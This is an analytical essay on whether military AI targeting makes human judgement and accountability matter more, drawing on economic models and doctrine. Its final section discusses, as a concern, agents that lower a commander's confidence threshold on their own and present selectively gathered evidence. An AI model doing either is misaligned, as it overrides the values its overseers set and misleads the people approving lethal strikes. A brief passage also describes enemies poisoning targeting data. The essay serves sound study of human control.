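# Human judgement and accountability in automated military decision-making

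## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Automated military decision-making is the use of software to do, or help people do, the work that leads up to a military action. This work includes sorting intelligence, identifying possible targets, choosing weapons and planning supplies. In some weapons, the software also starts the attack. The US military's main platform for automated decision-making is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the system had passed 100,000 users by September 2026, about double the January figure.

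Some scholars and officers conclude from this growth that human judgement, accountability and well-run institutions matter more as machines do more of the work. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made this case in a policy essay and then in a peer-reviewed article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), where they write that greater reliance on AI will make "the human element in war even more important, not less". Others fear that people are losing control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing said machine targeting may move faster than humans can check it. Both groups could be right, because "matter more" can mean several things.

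### One target, step by step

Suppose that, during a war, a satellite photographs trucks unloading at a warehouse on the edge of a town. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out six phases that lie between a commander's aims and the aftermath of a strike. (It is the latest edition open to the public. The Pentagon has revised it twice since, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report.)

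The commander first states objectives and priorities, in this case to stop shells from reaching the enemy's artillery. Analysts then open an electronic folder on the warehouse and work out what it does for the enemy. If they might be misreading the building, or if civilians use it too, the commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet it. A board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Separately, staff keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places. In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the building, and trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. The commander then approves, rejects or amends the list of targets, and planners assign forces. A unit plans and flies the mission. Finally, staff assess what the strike did, and their findings inform the next round. Targets found too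 late for the plan go through a faster process, usually within the current 24 hours.

Software is now involved in much of this. Maven takes in data from satellites, drones and radar and automatically identifies vehicles, buildings and weapons stores, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian article that draws on Reuters. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed the system turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighing the available forces and presenting a commander with options. A machine could spot the trucks, label the building an ammunition store and propose an aircraft. People still choose the objective, decide whether to believe the label, settle how much risk to civilians the objective can justify, and approve the strike. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid anyone to settle the decision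 "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and the most sensitive cases go to the defence secretary or the president.

### Two meanings of judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction is filling in missing information from available data. It can be about the present as well as the future, so "this building is probably an ammunition store" is a prediction. Judgement, for them, is setting payoffs, which means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. Action is carrying out the choice.

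A little arithmetic shows how the parts fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the warehouse holds ammunition, *V* the worth of destroying it if it does, and *L* the loss if it turns out to be a food store full of workers. Counting a decision to hold fire as zero, a strike is worth making only when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. A commander who thinks the mistake nine times as bad as the success is good needs *p* above 0.90. One who thinks it ninety-nine times as bad needs *p* above 0.99. If the software reports 0.95, the first commander strikes and the second does not, and no improvement in the software's accuracy would tell them which of them has the right values. (A military lawyer would add that the law forbids some strikes however the sums come out.)

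An older idea of judgement, which goes back to Aristotle, is less about weighing outcomes than about seeing what a particular case calls for. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) defends a version of it. The paper uses the "naked soldier", a stock example in military ethics in which an enemy combatant, and so a lawful target, is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A targeting system could identify the man correctly and still miss whatever makes a person with a rifle hesitate. At the warehouse, an analyst might notice that the people by the loading door are queuing with empty bags, though nobody had listed queues as something to look for.

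The economists' scheme does not obviously account for that moment, since it attaches payoffs to outcomes that somebody has already thought of. The two ideas do overlap, because Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that in complicated cases nobody can fix the judgement in advance and people must make it afresh with each prediction. An Air Force doctrine note makes part of this point too, cautioning that AI lacks context sensitivity and reasoning, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). But the difference between the ideas matters for testing. A machine that correctly applied a commander's stated payoffs would satisfy the economic definition, because a person had supplied the judgement beforehand. Wood and Rebera would still ask whether it would have stopped at the queue. A usable definition has to cover both ideas, so judgement here means deciding what outcomes are worth, which errors are tolerable and whether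 a case fits the rule.

Real staff work mixes these categories. An analyst who decides that a two-year-old photograph is good enough, for example, is both estimating a fact and tolerating an error. An older edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (the current one is from May 2026) describes targeting as "inherently estimative" and "not mechanical", and calls for planners, operators, intelligence staff and lawyers to do it together.

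### Who starts the action

A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions, and a person may accept or reject what it offers. Such systems date from the 1970s. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the early ones ran on hand-written decision trees, whereas recent ones learn patterns from data. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The same recognition software can be used in either kind of system. Wood and Rebera imagine software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the software only advises, a guard can look at the footage, see no weapon and take no further action. In an autonomous weapon, the same mistake may lead to an attack that nobody can call off.

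People in the field describe the human's role by its position relative to a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must start each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene, but the weapon is still autonomous. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Officials and scholars dispute where the boundaries lie. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the lack of any agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons". The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" with the British "appropriate human oversight".

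None of these labels specifies what the person does. Somebody in the loop may have ten seconds to decide and no idea how the software reached its answer. Two common errors are automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting output that deserves to be followed. Both depend on how accurate the machine is, so an approval rate alone is poor evidence of either. An officer who accepts 98 recommendations in 100 may be approving them without scrutiny or may be using a very accurate machine.

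### Accountability, blame and the law

Suppose the strike goes ahead and the warehouse turns out to have been handing out food for the past year. The commander had read the folder carefully, and everything in it indicated that the warehouse held ammunition. The office that records civilian sites had stopped updating its records when two posts fell vacant, and a senior official who knew what the records were for had left the posts empty.

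Probably no individual is legally liable, since a court would struggle to find a crime in an honest and reasonable mistake. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish, so it does not apply if no subordinate committed one. Much of the moral responsibility belongs to the official. Accountability means that a named person or body must explain the decision, can be examined on it and can face consequences. Here that is the commander, who may have to answer to an inquiry and could lose the post despite being the least to blame of anyone involved. Military doctrine also tends to leave accountability with the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that when intelligence agencies vet a target, their answers clarify the risk of a strike and do not "reduce or share in" it.

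A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed because no one had enough control or foresight. This case is not a responsibility gap, because the official had both.

The vacant posts are an example of institutional quality, meaning how well an armed force trains, staffs, tests, keeps its data, reviews its decisions and corrects its errors. This quality should be measured by things an outsider could check before anything goes wrong. If we instead call a force well run because it makes few mistakes, "good institutions prevent mistakes" becomes true by definition. An outsider could check how many hours of training the people who approve targets get, whether that training includes cases where the software is wrong, and how many analysts and lawyers there are for each hundred targets. Other measures are whether anyone has tested the software on the terrain where the force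 is using it, whether reviews of bad strikes change anything, and the average age of entries on the no-strike list, which US doctrine expects staff to update continuously. The Pentagon has its own reasons to care about these measures. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes an official manual on the "negative strategic repercussions" that careless target development can bring.

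### Three versions of the claim

"Judgement matters more" can mean that good judgement becomes more valuable, that more of it is needed, or that people exercise more of it. These do not always change together. Suppose a headquarters handles 20 targets a day before automation, and each needs half an hour of careful thought, or ten hours in total. Software raises the number of targets to 200. Clear rules settle 160 of them, but the other 40 still need half an hour each, so the need for judgement doubles to 20 hours. Meanwhile, the headquarters has cut its staff because the software performs so well, and the remaining people have only five hours to give, or seven and a half minutes for each hard case. They therefore exercise less judgement than before, although more is needed. Good judgement may well have become more valuable too, since each rule an officer approves now governs scores of strikes.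 If rules could settle all but six of the 200 targets, the need would instead fall to three hours.

If automation makes human judgement more valuable, the gap in results between good and poor judgement should widen as automation spreads. The claim would be less credible if forces with skilled and unskilled commanders did about equally well once both had the same software, or if machines came to supply the judgement themselves. More frequent mistakes would not refute it, because judgement can become more valuable while decisions get worse. Goldfarb and Lindsay call AI's overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate", in a passage reproduced on the website OODA Loop.

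The claim about need requires a standard for what the judgement must achieve. A fair reading is the amount it takes to keep errors and unlawful strikes at or below their old level. Goldfarb and Lindsay make this claim as well as the one about value, sometimes together, and they expect people throughout an organisation "to make more judgment calls". A force that met the standard while making fewer such calls would be evidence against the claim about need. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks something close to this is possible. It studied ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties, and concluded that decision-support systems could let staff do both faster and with less manpower while keeping quality and human judgement. That is a projection about logistics and scheduling, and some of the labour saved is surely typing and arithmetic, so it weakens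 the claim about need without refuting it. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a finite resource that tired or overloaded commanders run down. A commander who hands a task to a machine saves some judgement but uses some in deciding which task to hand over and within what limits.

Whether people exercise more judgement is a question of fact. Shorter reviews, fewer staff with the authority to refuse, and a failure to catch errors planted by testers would all be evidence against the claim that they do. A Pentagon official's assurance, in the report NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop is weak evidence because it concerns whether a person was present. Harper reported that a Pentagon official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. That pace is only a hint of how much judgement people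 exercised, because hundreds of them may have worked in parallel and analysts may have prepared many of the target folders years earlier.

Accountability and institutional quality divide in the same way. An armed force may need more lawyers and investigators than before and employ fewer.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Military history covers decades and its outcomes are known, so it is a good guide to whether earlier machines removed human work or moved it elsewhere. It cannot establish that software which interprets information will follow the pattern of machines that moved shells or relayed messages. Official inquiries give the closest view of failures of judgement, often minute by minute and with access to documents that nobody else sees. But governments open inquiries when something has gone wrong, so inquiries cannot show how often judgement fails, and they seldom count the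 disasters that a machine or a sceptical officer averted.

Experiments can establish cause because researchers can randomly choose which participants receive machine advice. They are the best evidence on automation bias and algorithm aversion, but no lives are at stake, and an afternoon at a screen poorly represents the conditions people face several weeks into a war. Reports from recent AI-assisted wars cover decisions with real stakes, but the facts come from officials defending a programme, companies selling a product and anonymous insiders, and nobody can rerun the war without the software to see what would have changed.

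Doctrine records what commanders are supposed to do, so a change in its wording is good evidence of what a force intends but weak evidence of what happens in practice. Audits get closer to practice because auditors count vacant posts and missing tests. They are probably the best source on institutional quality, but they can rarely connect a vacant post to a particular strike.

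## The economic argument that cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

The fullest argument that AI makes human judgement more valuable comes from economists, who first made it about businesses. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described artificial intelligence as a fall in the price of prediction and asked what becomes more valuable as a result. Goldfarb and Lindsay later applied the question to war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which should make its complements, data and judgement, more valuable. But reliable data is scarce in war, and the people involved disagree about what they want. An armed force that relies more on AI will therefore depend more on the people who supply the judgement.

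Some of these premises hold up better than others, and two of them pull against each other.

### Why complements gain value

Military writers often describe a decision as an "OODA loop", a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Goldfarb and Lindsay map their scheme onto this cycle, with prediction as orienting and judgement as deciding. In their account of military history, successive machines moved human work from one part of the cycle to another, and they expect machine learning to move it from orienting to deciding.

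The economic argument is that cheaper prediction increases demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread leads people to eat more bread and buy more butter. Steven Fino, a US Air Force officer, applies this idea to armed forces in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*. More predictions give people more payoffs to evaluate and more decisions to make. Fino expects military planners to become "reward function engineers", an economists' term for people who understand both an organisation's goals and what its machines can do. But Fino warns that even if a system still needs human skills, it may not keep the same people.

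The analogy works only while people buy bread and butter separately. A bakery that started selling buttered rolls could put the butter shop out of business. Automation can similarly give users prediction and judgement together, once somebody has written the judgement into the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for this, but they expect it only in a few restrictive categories of well-defined task. Their argument is weaker if there are more of these categories than they expect.

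### Which tasks suit machines

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort cases by whether there are plenty of relevant data and whether anyone can define the judgement in advance. The resulting two-by-two table has an example in each cell.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work as a team (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

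Resupplying an artillery battery belongs in the top left, because years of records show how fast guns use shells and everybody agrees that running out is bad. Intelligence work belongs in the bottom left, because there is plenty of drone footage but what matters in it changes with the mission. The top right is the dangerous cell, because the goal of destroying rocket launchers is clear, but software trained on few examples of the local type may target a water tanker instead. Whether to accept a ceasefire belongs in the bottom right, because there are hardly any comparable cases and no agreed way to score the result.

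The economists' own mathematics casts some doubt on that last cell. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) ranks situations from the most common to the rarest. In the common ones, people know the best action and can program a machine to take it. In the rarest, nobody can tell which situation has arisen or what would work better than the default action, so a machine can apply the default. That leaves people the situations in between, which are too unusual for a ready-made answer but which a machine can still identify reliably. The paper presents this as speculation and concludes that the most complex tasks may be "more, not less, amenable to automation".

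Their model, however, includes a safe action with a known payoff, which is only sometimes available in war. A sentry gun can hold fire on anything it fails to recognise, and this is usually a sensible default. The captain of a warship has no safe action when an unidentified aircraft approaches, because firing and holding fire could each kill hundreds of people. Goldfarb and Lindsay's bottom-right cell seems right for cases like the captain's but doubtful for cases like the sentry gun's.

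### What a wrong threshold costs

The arithmetic of the warehouse rearranges into a general rule. With *B* for the benefit of striking a valid target and *H* for the harm of striking a mistaken one, a strike is worth making when the probability of a valid target, *p*, passes a threshold:

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how the parts interact. If *B* is 1, an officer who sets *H* at 20 needs a probability above 20/21, or 95.2%, while one who sets *H* at 4 needs a probability above 80%.

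Now suppose software proposes 1,000 buildings. It gives 600 a probability of 0.97 and 400 a probability of 0.85, and both figures are accurate. The stricter officer strikes only the 600 rated 0.97 and should expect 18 mistakes, while the looser officer strikes all 1,000 and should expect 78.

If *H* is really 20, the stricter officer comes out ahead by 222 units, because 582 valid strikes bring in 582 and 18 mistakes cost 360. The 400 extra strikes hit 340 valid targets and 60 wrong buildings. They bring in 340 and cost 1,200, for a net loss of 860, which more than wipes out the gain from the first 600. With only 100 candidates in the same mix, the same misjudgement would have cost 86. Software that finds ten times as many candidates makes a wrong value of *H* ten times as expensive. (Too much caution has a price as well. If *H* is really 4, an officer who insists on 95.2% gives up a gain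 of 100.)

Avoiding the loss doesn't take ten times as much thought, though, because the officer chooses *H* once for every building on the list. A week spent getting it right now prevents a loss of 860 instead of 86. A headquarters in which ten officers each weighed 100 cases could instead have one officer write a threshold for all 1,000. The value of judgement would then have risen tenfold, while the number of people exercising it fell from ten to one.

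A single *H* is right only if the buildings are alike, and a depot beside a school differs from one in a desert. Under US doctrine, a number alone already cannot decide a strike that may kill civilians. But the example does show that the value of judgement is a separate question from how much of it is needed. The bread-and-butter argument supports the claim that judgement becomes more valuable, but by itself it is little help in predicting how many people an armed force will want.

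It also shows that better prediction can lead to more mistakes in total, a point the argument tends to underplay. Without the scores, the stricter officer would know only that about 92% of the 1,000 buildings were valid targets. That is below the officer's 95.2% threshold, so the officer would strike none of them and make no mistaken strikes. With the scores, the officer strikes 600 and expects 18 mistakes. The policy may be good by the officer's own values, but the people in those 18 buildings are worse off. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue more generally in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that prediction lets people make riskier decisions and may widen the spread of outcomes.

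### When better prediction makes judgement matter less

Making the software more accurate has a different effect from having it find more candidates. Suppose better sensors split the 400 doubtful buildings into 340 that are 99% likely to be valid targets and 60 that are about 6% likely. Both officers now strike the same 940 buildings and leave the same 60 alone. One still thinks a mistake is five times as bad as the other does, but their disagreement no longer affects which buildings they strike.

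The economists' own example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, it knows whether to approve it. It has to weigh the cost of letting a fraud through against the cost of turning away an honest customer only when it is unsure. In war, certainty would also remove the need to weigh possible errors, but a commander who was certain of the target, and certain that civilians would die with it, would still have to judge whether destroying it was worth their deaths.

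The 2018 model has a subtler limit. In the model, judgement means working out what a risky action would bring in each possible situation, which takes time. Suppose a staff officer can hold fire, worth 6, or strike, worth 10 if striking is right and −20 if it is wrong. The officer faces one of two equally likely situations. In each, a strike has an even chance of being right, and the officer can find out whether it is right only by thinking it through. A score from 0 to 1 measures the officer's judgement, where 1 means the officer finds the answer instantly and loses nothing in doing so.

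With these invented payoffs, raising the officer's score from 0.75 to 0.9 is worth nothing without software, because thinking through both situations would still take too long and the officer does best to hold fire. If software identifies the situation perfectly, the same improvement is worth 1.2, which is the complementarity Goldfarb and Lindsay have in mind. But raising the score from 0.9 to 1 is worth 1.0 without the software and only 0.8 with it, because a very quick thinker could have worked through both situations unaided, and the software makes half of that work unnecessary. In the model, prediction and judgement are complements when judgement is hard enough that people ration it, but not so hard that nobody attempts it. When judgement is easier than that, they are substitutes.

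The difficulty of judgement in war seems to support Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, but judgement may sometimes be too difficult for the argument to hold. An exhausted watch officer with ten seconds to decide may be unable to weigh the options and may take the default action instead. In that case, a better prediction does not make the officer's judgement more valuable.

In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish "opportunity judgment", the ability to spot that something is worth doing or improving, from "payoff judgment", the ability to know which action suits the situation. The analyst who noticed the queue at the warehouse door was exercising something close to opportunity judgement. In their model, a better tool always raises the value of opportunity judgement, but it raises the value of payoff judgement only if users don't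 reduce their effort too much. People with a good tool put in less effort, and if effort falls so far that the work succeeds less often, knowing what to do with a success is worth less too.

The available evidence on this theory comes from civilian life. If the theory is right, AI should widen the gap between people with good and poor judgement. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre workers who received AI suggestions. Workers solved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved, so the gap narrowed. Agrawal and colleagues argue that call-centre skill was mostly skill at predicting the best answer, and that mistakes there had minor consequences. This is reasonable, but it is an explanation after the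 fact, and the theory is hard to disprove if a narrowing gap can be attributed to prediction and a widening one to judgement.

Most of the workplace studies that Agrawal and colleagues review found a similar pattern to the call-centre study, but the exceptions are more relevant to armed forces. In a Kenyan study, AI advice did not help the worst-performing small businesses. In a university debating competition, a researcher gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved at refutation and credibility. This is close to what the theory predicts, although the study did not measure judgement separately. On this evidence, the claim that judgement becomes more valuable seems right for some tasks and wrong for others. Skill at weighing serious mistakes is the most likely to gain value.

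### Who ends up judging

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that leaders have a reason to keep decisions at the top when someone can fix the judgement in advance, because one decision can then govern a huge number of cases. When cases differ too much for that, decisions move away from the top. In their medical example, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a developer could write the treatment into the software and leave the doctor little to do. But for diabetes, depression and hypertension, treatment varies with the patient, so the doctor stays in charge.

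Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the outward movement of judgement, towards junior leaders, to dominate in war. Their model is the "strategic corporal", a phrase popularised in 1999 by General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps. Krulak argued that small tactical acts can have strategic consequences in politically complicated operations, so the character and judgement of very junior leaders matter more. Goldfarb and Lindsay point to the scandals over targeting errors and prisoner abuse in Iraq and Afghanistan. AI would extend the corporal's reach further. The corporal would have to judge whether the data behind a prediction are good and whether acting on it helps the mission. The corporal would also need to be "a talented hacker", able to reprogram systems when something unforeseen happens.

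The hacker part of that job description now looks outdated. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, Goldfarb says he did not anticipate how quickly coding would become a prediction problem. A corporal who can describe a fault to a coding model may not need to be a programmer. The other part still seems right, because describing the fault does not tell the corporal whether to trust the picture on the screen.

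Spreading judgement also creates problems. More people can block a decision, so offices second-guess one another or trade favours. Politicians get drawn into tactical detail, and soldiers get drawn into politics. Responsibility can also be shared so widely that nobody is responsible.

The theory does not settle which force is stronger, because that depends on how many cases fit a rule. Both can operate at once, with one officer setting *H* for the whole list and junior staff handling the buildings that do not fit. The person at the top may not be an officer. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, argues that in practice the people who control the data and other inputs choose an AI system's objectives. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb advises organisations to work out what matters to them before they talk to vendors, because choosing a vendor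 means delegating many of their values to it. An engineer who picks the default score at which a building appears on a commander's screen has made part of the trade-off before any officer sees the list.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that judgement fixed in advance is brittle, which counts against moving decisions to the top of an organisation. If a set of rules catches nine in ten of the opportunities a person would spot and nine in ten of the right responses, it delivers at most 81% of what the person would, other things being equal, because the losses multiply. Better tools make the flexible person more productive, so full automation can become less attractive as the technology improves. But the model compares one person with one machine, and the economists say it leaves out scale, which is most of automation's appeal to a headquarters striking hundreds of targets a day.

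### What an intelligent enemy would do

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if an armed force draws its strength from data and judgement, its enemies have a reason to attack both. An enemy can poison the data, adopt tactics the software has never seen, spread disinformation, offer targets that are morally awkward to hit, or try to split alliances and turn the public against the war. They therefore expect AI-enabled wars to be long, ambiguous and controversial, whereas many other writers expect them to be fast.

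The example of the 1,000 buildings shows how such attacks would work. Suppose the enemy puts up 100 dummy depots and the software scores each of them at 0.97. Nothing on the screen reveals the deception, so the stricter officer now strikes 700 buildings, 118 of them wrongly. This turns a gain of 222 into a loss of 1,778.

Alternatively, the enemy could leave the data alone, film every mistaken strike and show the footage to the attacker's allies. If that doubles the political harm of a mistake from 20 to 40, the threshold rises to 97.6% and the officer stops striking. The same campaign would have achieved nothing against a force that had no scores and so was already holding fire. This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that reliance on prediction makes judgement a more attractive target, though they accept that enemies have always attacked political will.

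The forecast about long wars is less certain, and Lindsay has become more guarded about outcomes. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) starts from a standard theory in which war is a failure of bargaining. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so they should prefer a deal if they are well informed. They fight because they are unsure of each other's strength or resolve. AI could change the balance of power, the cost of fighting, the demands each side makes and the uncertainty, and these changes may have opposing effects on the likelihood of war. For example, an attacker that sends robots risks no soldiers, so the target cannot tell whether it would keep fighting if its own people were dying. The target may then try to find out by killing civilians. Lindsay cites research on Pakistan that is consistent with this, where militants under drone attack tended to carry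 out more attacks on civilians. Lindsay calls the overall impact of AI on national security indeterminate.

### Whether war lacks data and agreed aims

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) gives the most detailed defence of the premise that war is poorly suited to prediction. If both sides could foresee the result, they would usually settle, so the outbreak of a war is evidence that at least one side misread the situation. Lindsay also compares war with eight conditions that Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for successful machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback, no long chains of common-sense reasoning, no need to explain the answer, and a world that does not change quickly. War fails nearly all of them. Only tolerance for error looks easy to meet, but errors are not tolerable in nuclear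 operations or a hostage rescue. If AI speeds up war, the condition about change becomes harder to meet, because what the AI has learned goes out of date sooner.

This argument is persuasive about war as a whole but less so about particular tasks such as recognising a truck from above, which is a fairly stable problem with plenty of examples. Lindsay agrees that military AI works where the problem is well defined and an organisation supports it. Institutions have to set data standards, maintain the records and settle disputes about priorities before a prediction is useful. On this view institutions are themselves a complement to AI, which supports the claim about well-run institutions better than the bread-and-butter analogy does. It also changes how to compare armed forces. Goldfarb and Lindsay ask whether China's military has the technical skill, flexibility and operational experience to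 make its AI work in wartime, rather than how much AI it owns.

The premise about contested aims is stronger. Kasy argues that AI applications usually cause controversy because people dispute the chosen objective rather than because the system failed to achieve it. In war, people also dispute what is worth killing and dying for, a decision Lindsay calls the pinnacle of judgement. If one government in an alliance sets *H* at 4 and another sets it at 20, the alliance has no single value to give the software, and more computing power will not resolve the disagreement.

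But the shortage of data fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument, in which people become more important because machines predict cheaply and well. If poor data make prediction in war unreliable, people stay important because the machines work badly. Goldfarb and Lindsay use both lines of reasoning, expecting the human complements to AI to be "as important as ever" in war in one place and the human element to become "even more important" in another. Poor data support only the weaker claim, that people will stay as important as before, and that support shrinks as the software improves.

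### Whether AI progress was only progress in prediction

In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that nearly every impressive achievement of AI, such as route planning, image recognition, translation and victories at Go, had been a triumph of prediction. They contrasted these achievements with progress towards automating the human mind. Their description was fair at the time, but two years later ChatGPT was writing essays and computer code.

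The theory's defenders answered that nothing fundamental had changed. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argue that systems which write and draw still make predictions and still need good data and human judgement. Lindsay had made the same argument a year earlier. This is a defensible description of how the systems work, but it does not show which jobs are safe from automation. If drafting a legal review of a strike counts as prediction because the software works out what a lawyer would write, then working out what a commander would decide also counts as prediction.

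Goldfarb more or less accepts this in the Justified Posteriors interview. He says a machine with enough data can in principle learn to predict judgement, and people then "move up the stack" to higher-level choices. He names three limits: there may never be enough data on some kinds of judgement, people's tastes change, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently. When a host objected that humans have the last problem too, he agreed. All three limits are severe in war, where major decisions are rare, aims shift, and no one sees the result of a strike that did not happen. Even so, they make predicting judgement difficult, not impossible.

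Goldfarb defends a narrower final limit. As long as machines exist to serve people, the wants they serve have to come from people. That seems right, but it guarantees people very little work, since a cabinet could satisfy it by stating its war aims once and leaving the rest to software.

Agrawal and colleagues say that their 2018 model assumes only humans can exercise judgement, so the formal theory cannot guarantee that judgement will remain human. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that most economic models still treat AI either as a replacement for labour or as a complement to human judgement that comes from outside the model. In their view, AI is absorbing any work that metrics can capture, including much that people used to call creative or analytical. If AI can also interpret a case and weigh the values at stake, as some evidence suggests, cheaper prediction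 could make judgement cheaper too, and the price argument would no longer favour people.

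## Whether machines can supply the judgement themselves

The price argument assumes that machines predict and people judge. Some newer software does not fit that division. An agent built on a language model can take an order in plain words, split it into tasks, choose what to look for and keep going until it has an answer. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that the features that make such agents useful in war also leave the people around them with little to decide. (The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it.)

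### How an agent takes over the choices

Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, expects language-model agents to take on data fusion and battle management soon. Data fusion combines feeds from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrols into one picture, and battle management assigns sensors and weapons to tasks. The company Anduril sells a platform, Lattice, that does both, although there is no public evidence that a language model runs it. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its Defense Innovation Unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

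In her main example, a commander says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks the system to work out which. Older software could raise an alarm when a vehicle crossed a line a programmer had drawn, but nobody had programmed it to look for a hostage. An agent could search all the feeds, find that three cameras had picked up a little blue that matched the hostage's clothing, and name a truck with the probability that the hostage was on it. The commander chose the aim but left the agent to decide what counted as evidence, which cameras to rely on and when it had searched enough.

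Davidovic traces these choices to four features, the first being initiative. In older systems, a programmer fixed the level of confidence at which the software had to consult a person. An agent can instead send another drone, or go ahead on weaker evidence because it has a record of tree shade altering the colour of a similar vehicle. In the arithmetic of the 1,000 buildings, accepting 80% where an officer wanted 95.2% is equivalent to cutting the harm of a mistake, *H*, from 20 to 4, and the agent could do this without any officer's agreement. Or the agent may have learned that 80% in the shade is as reliable as 95% in the open, which would improve its predictions without changing how it weighs harm. Somebody watching the screen would struggle to tell which had happened.

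Interpretation is the ability to make sense of messy and conflicting reports. For example, a drone might show four vehicles while a patrol describes a small convoy and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number. The agent works out what the mismatch means. It also interprets its own instructions, so the effect of even a written rule about when to consult a person depends on how the language model interprets it.

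A goal-directed agent breaks an order into smaller aims and reorders them as conditions change. If ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector, it might set up surveillance, identification and interception tasks, then rearrange them when a new radar track appears. Its actions serve the commander's intent only to the extent that it has interpreted that intent correctly. An agent with dynamic memory also uses past events in each choice. It might raise the threat rating of an area it rated low six hours ago because the latest radar data resemble those that preceded an earlier ambush. The agent can therefore treat two situations differently even when they look identical to an officer.

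An agent looking for ammunition stores might request more pictures of the trucks at the warehouse and none of the people queuing at the door, so the officer would receive a well-supported folder that didn't show those people.

### Whether a person elsewhere in the process is enough

Davidovic sets a modest minimum for human control, which is that human judgement should be part of the ordinary answer to why a force struck one target and not another. She thinks data fusion often settles which target a force strikes, so if an AI agent fuses the data, human control does not meet that minimum.

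Davidovic considers the objection that people already used their judgement when they designed and tested the agent, which many governments count as a form of control. She agrees that nobody has to decide every step, but once the agent has rewritten its sub-goals and drawn on its memory, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's may explain a particular strike. A critic could also propose that people supervise the agent as it works. She replies that too much happens for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need another agent, which would also have to interpret. People would then be judging whether the agents were behaving normally, not whether the truck is a fair target. She leaves open whether that kind of oversight could ever be sufficient.

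Most officers would object that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor decides to bring the charge, but anyone asking why an innocent person ended up in court would look at what the police officer left out.

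The comparison is a good one, but it may apply too widely. Commanders have always decided on evidence that others selected, so by this test a general who approves a list compiled by 40 analysts has hardly judged anything either. Davidovic could answer that the analysts are people, so some human judgement explains the strike, and an investigator can ask them about the missing video. That answer works well for responsibility, but it does less to show that the agent's selection would be worse than the analysts'.

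Designers also decide how much freedom an agent has. Davidovic recommends controls that are not left to a language model's interpretation, such as a fixed point at which the agent must stop and ask. An agent with enough of these controls might pass her test, so her conclusion that some agents cannot be justified in lethal work "under current and foreseeable conditions" is most convincing for agents with few limits.

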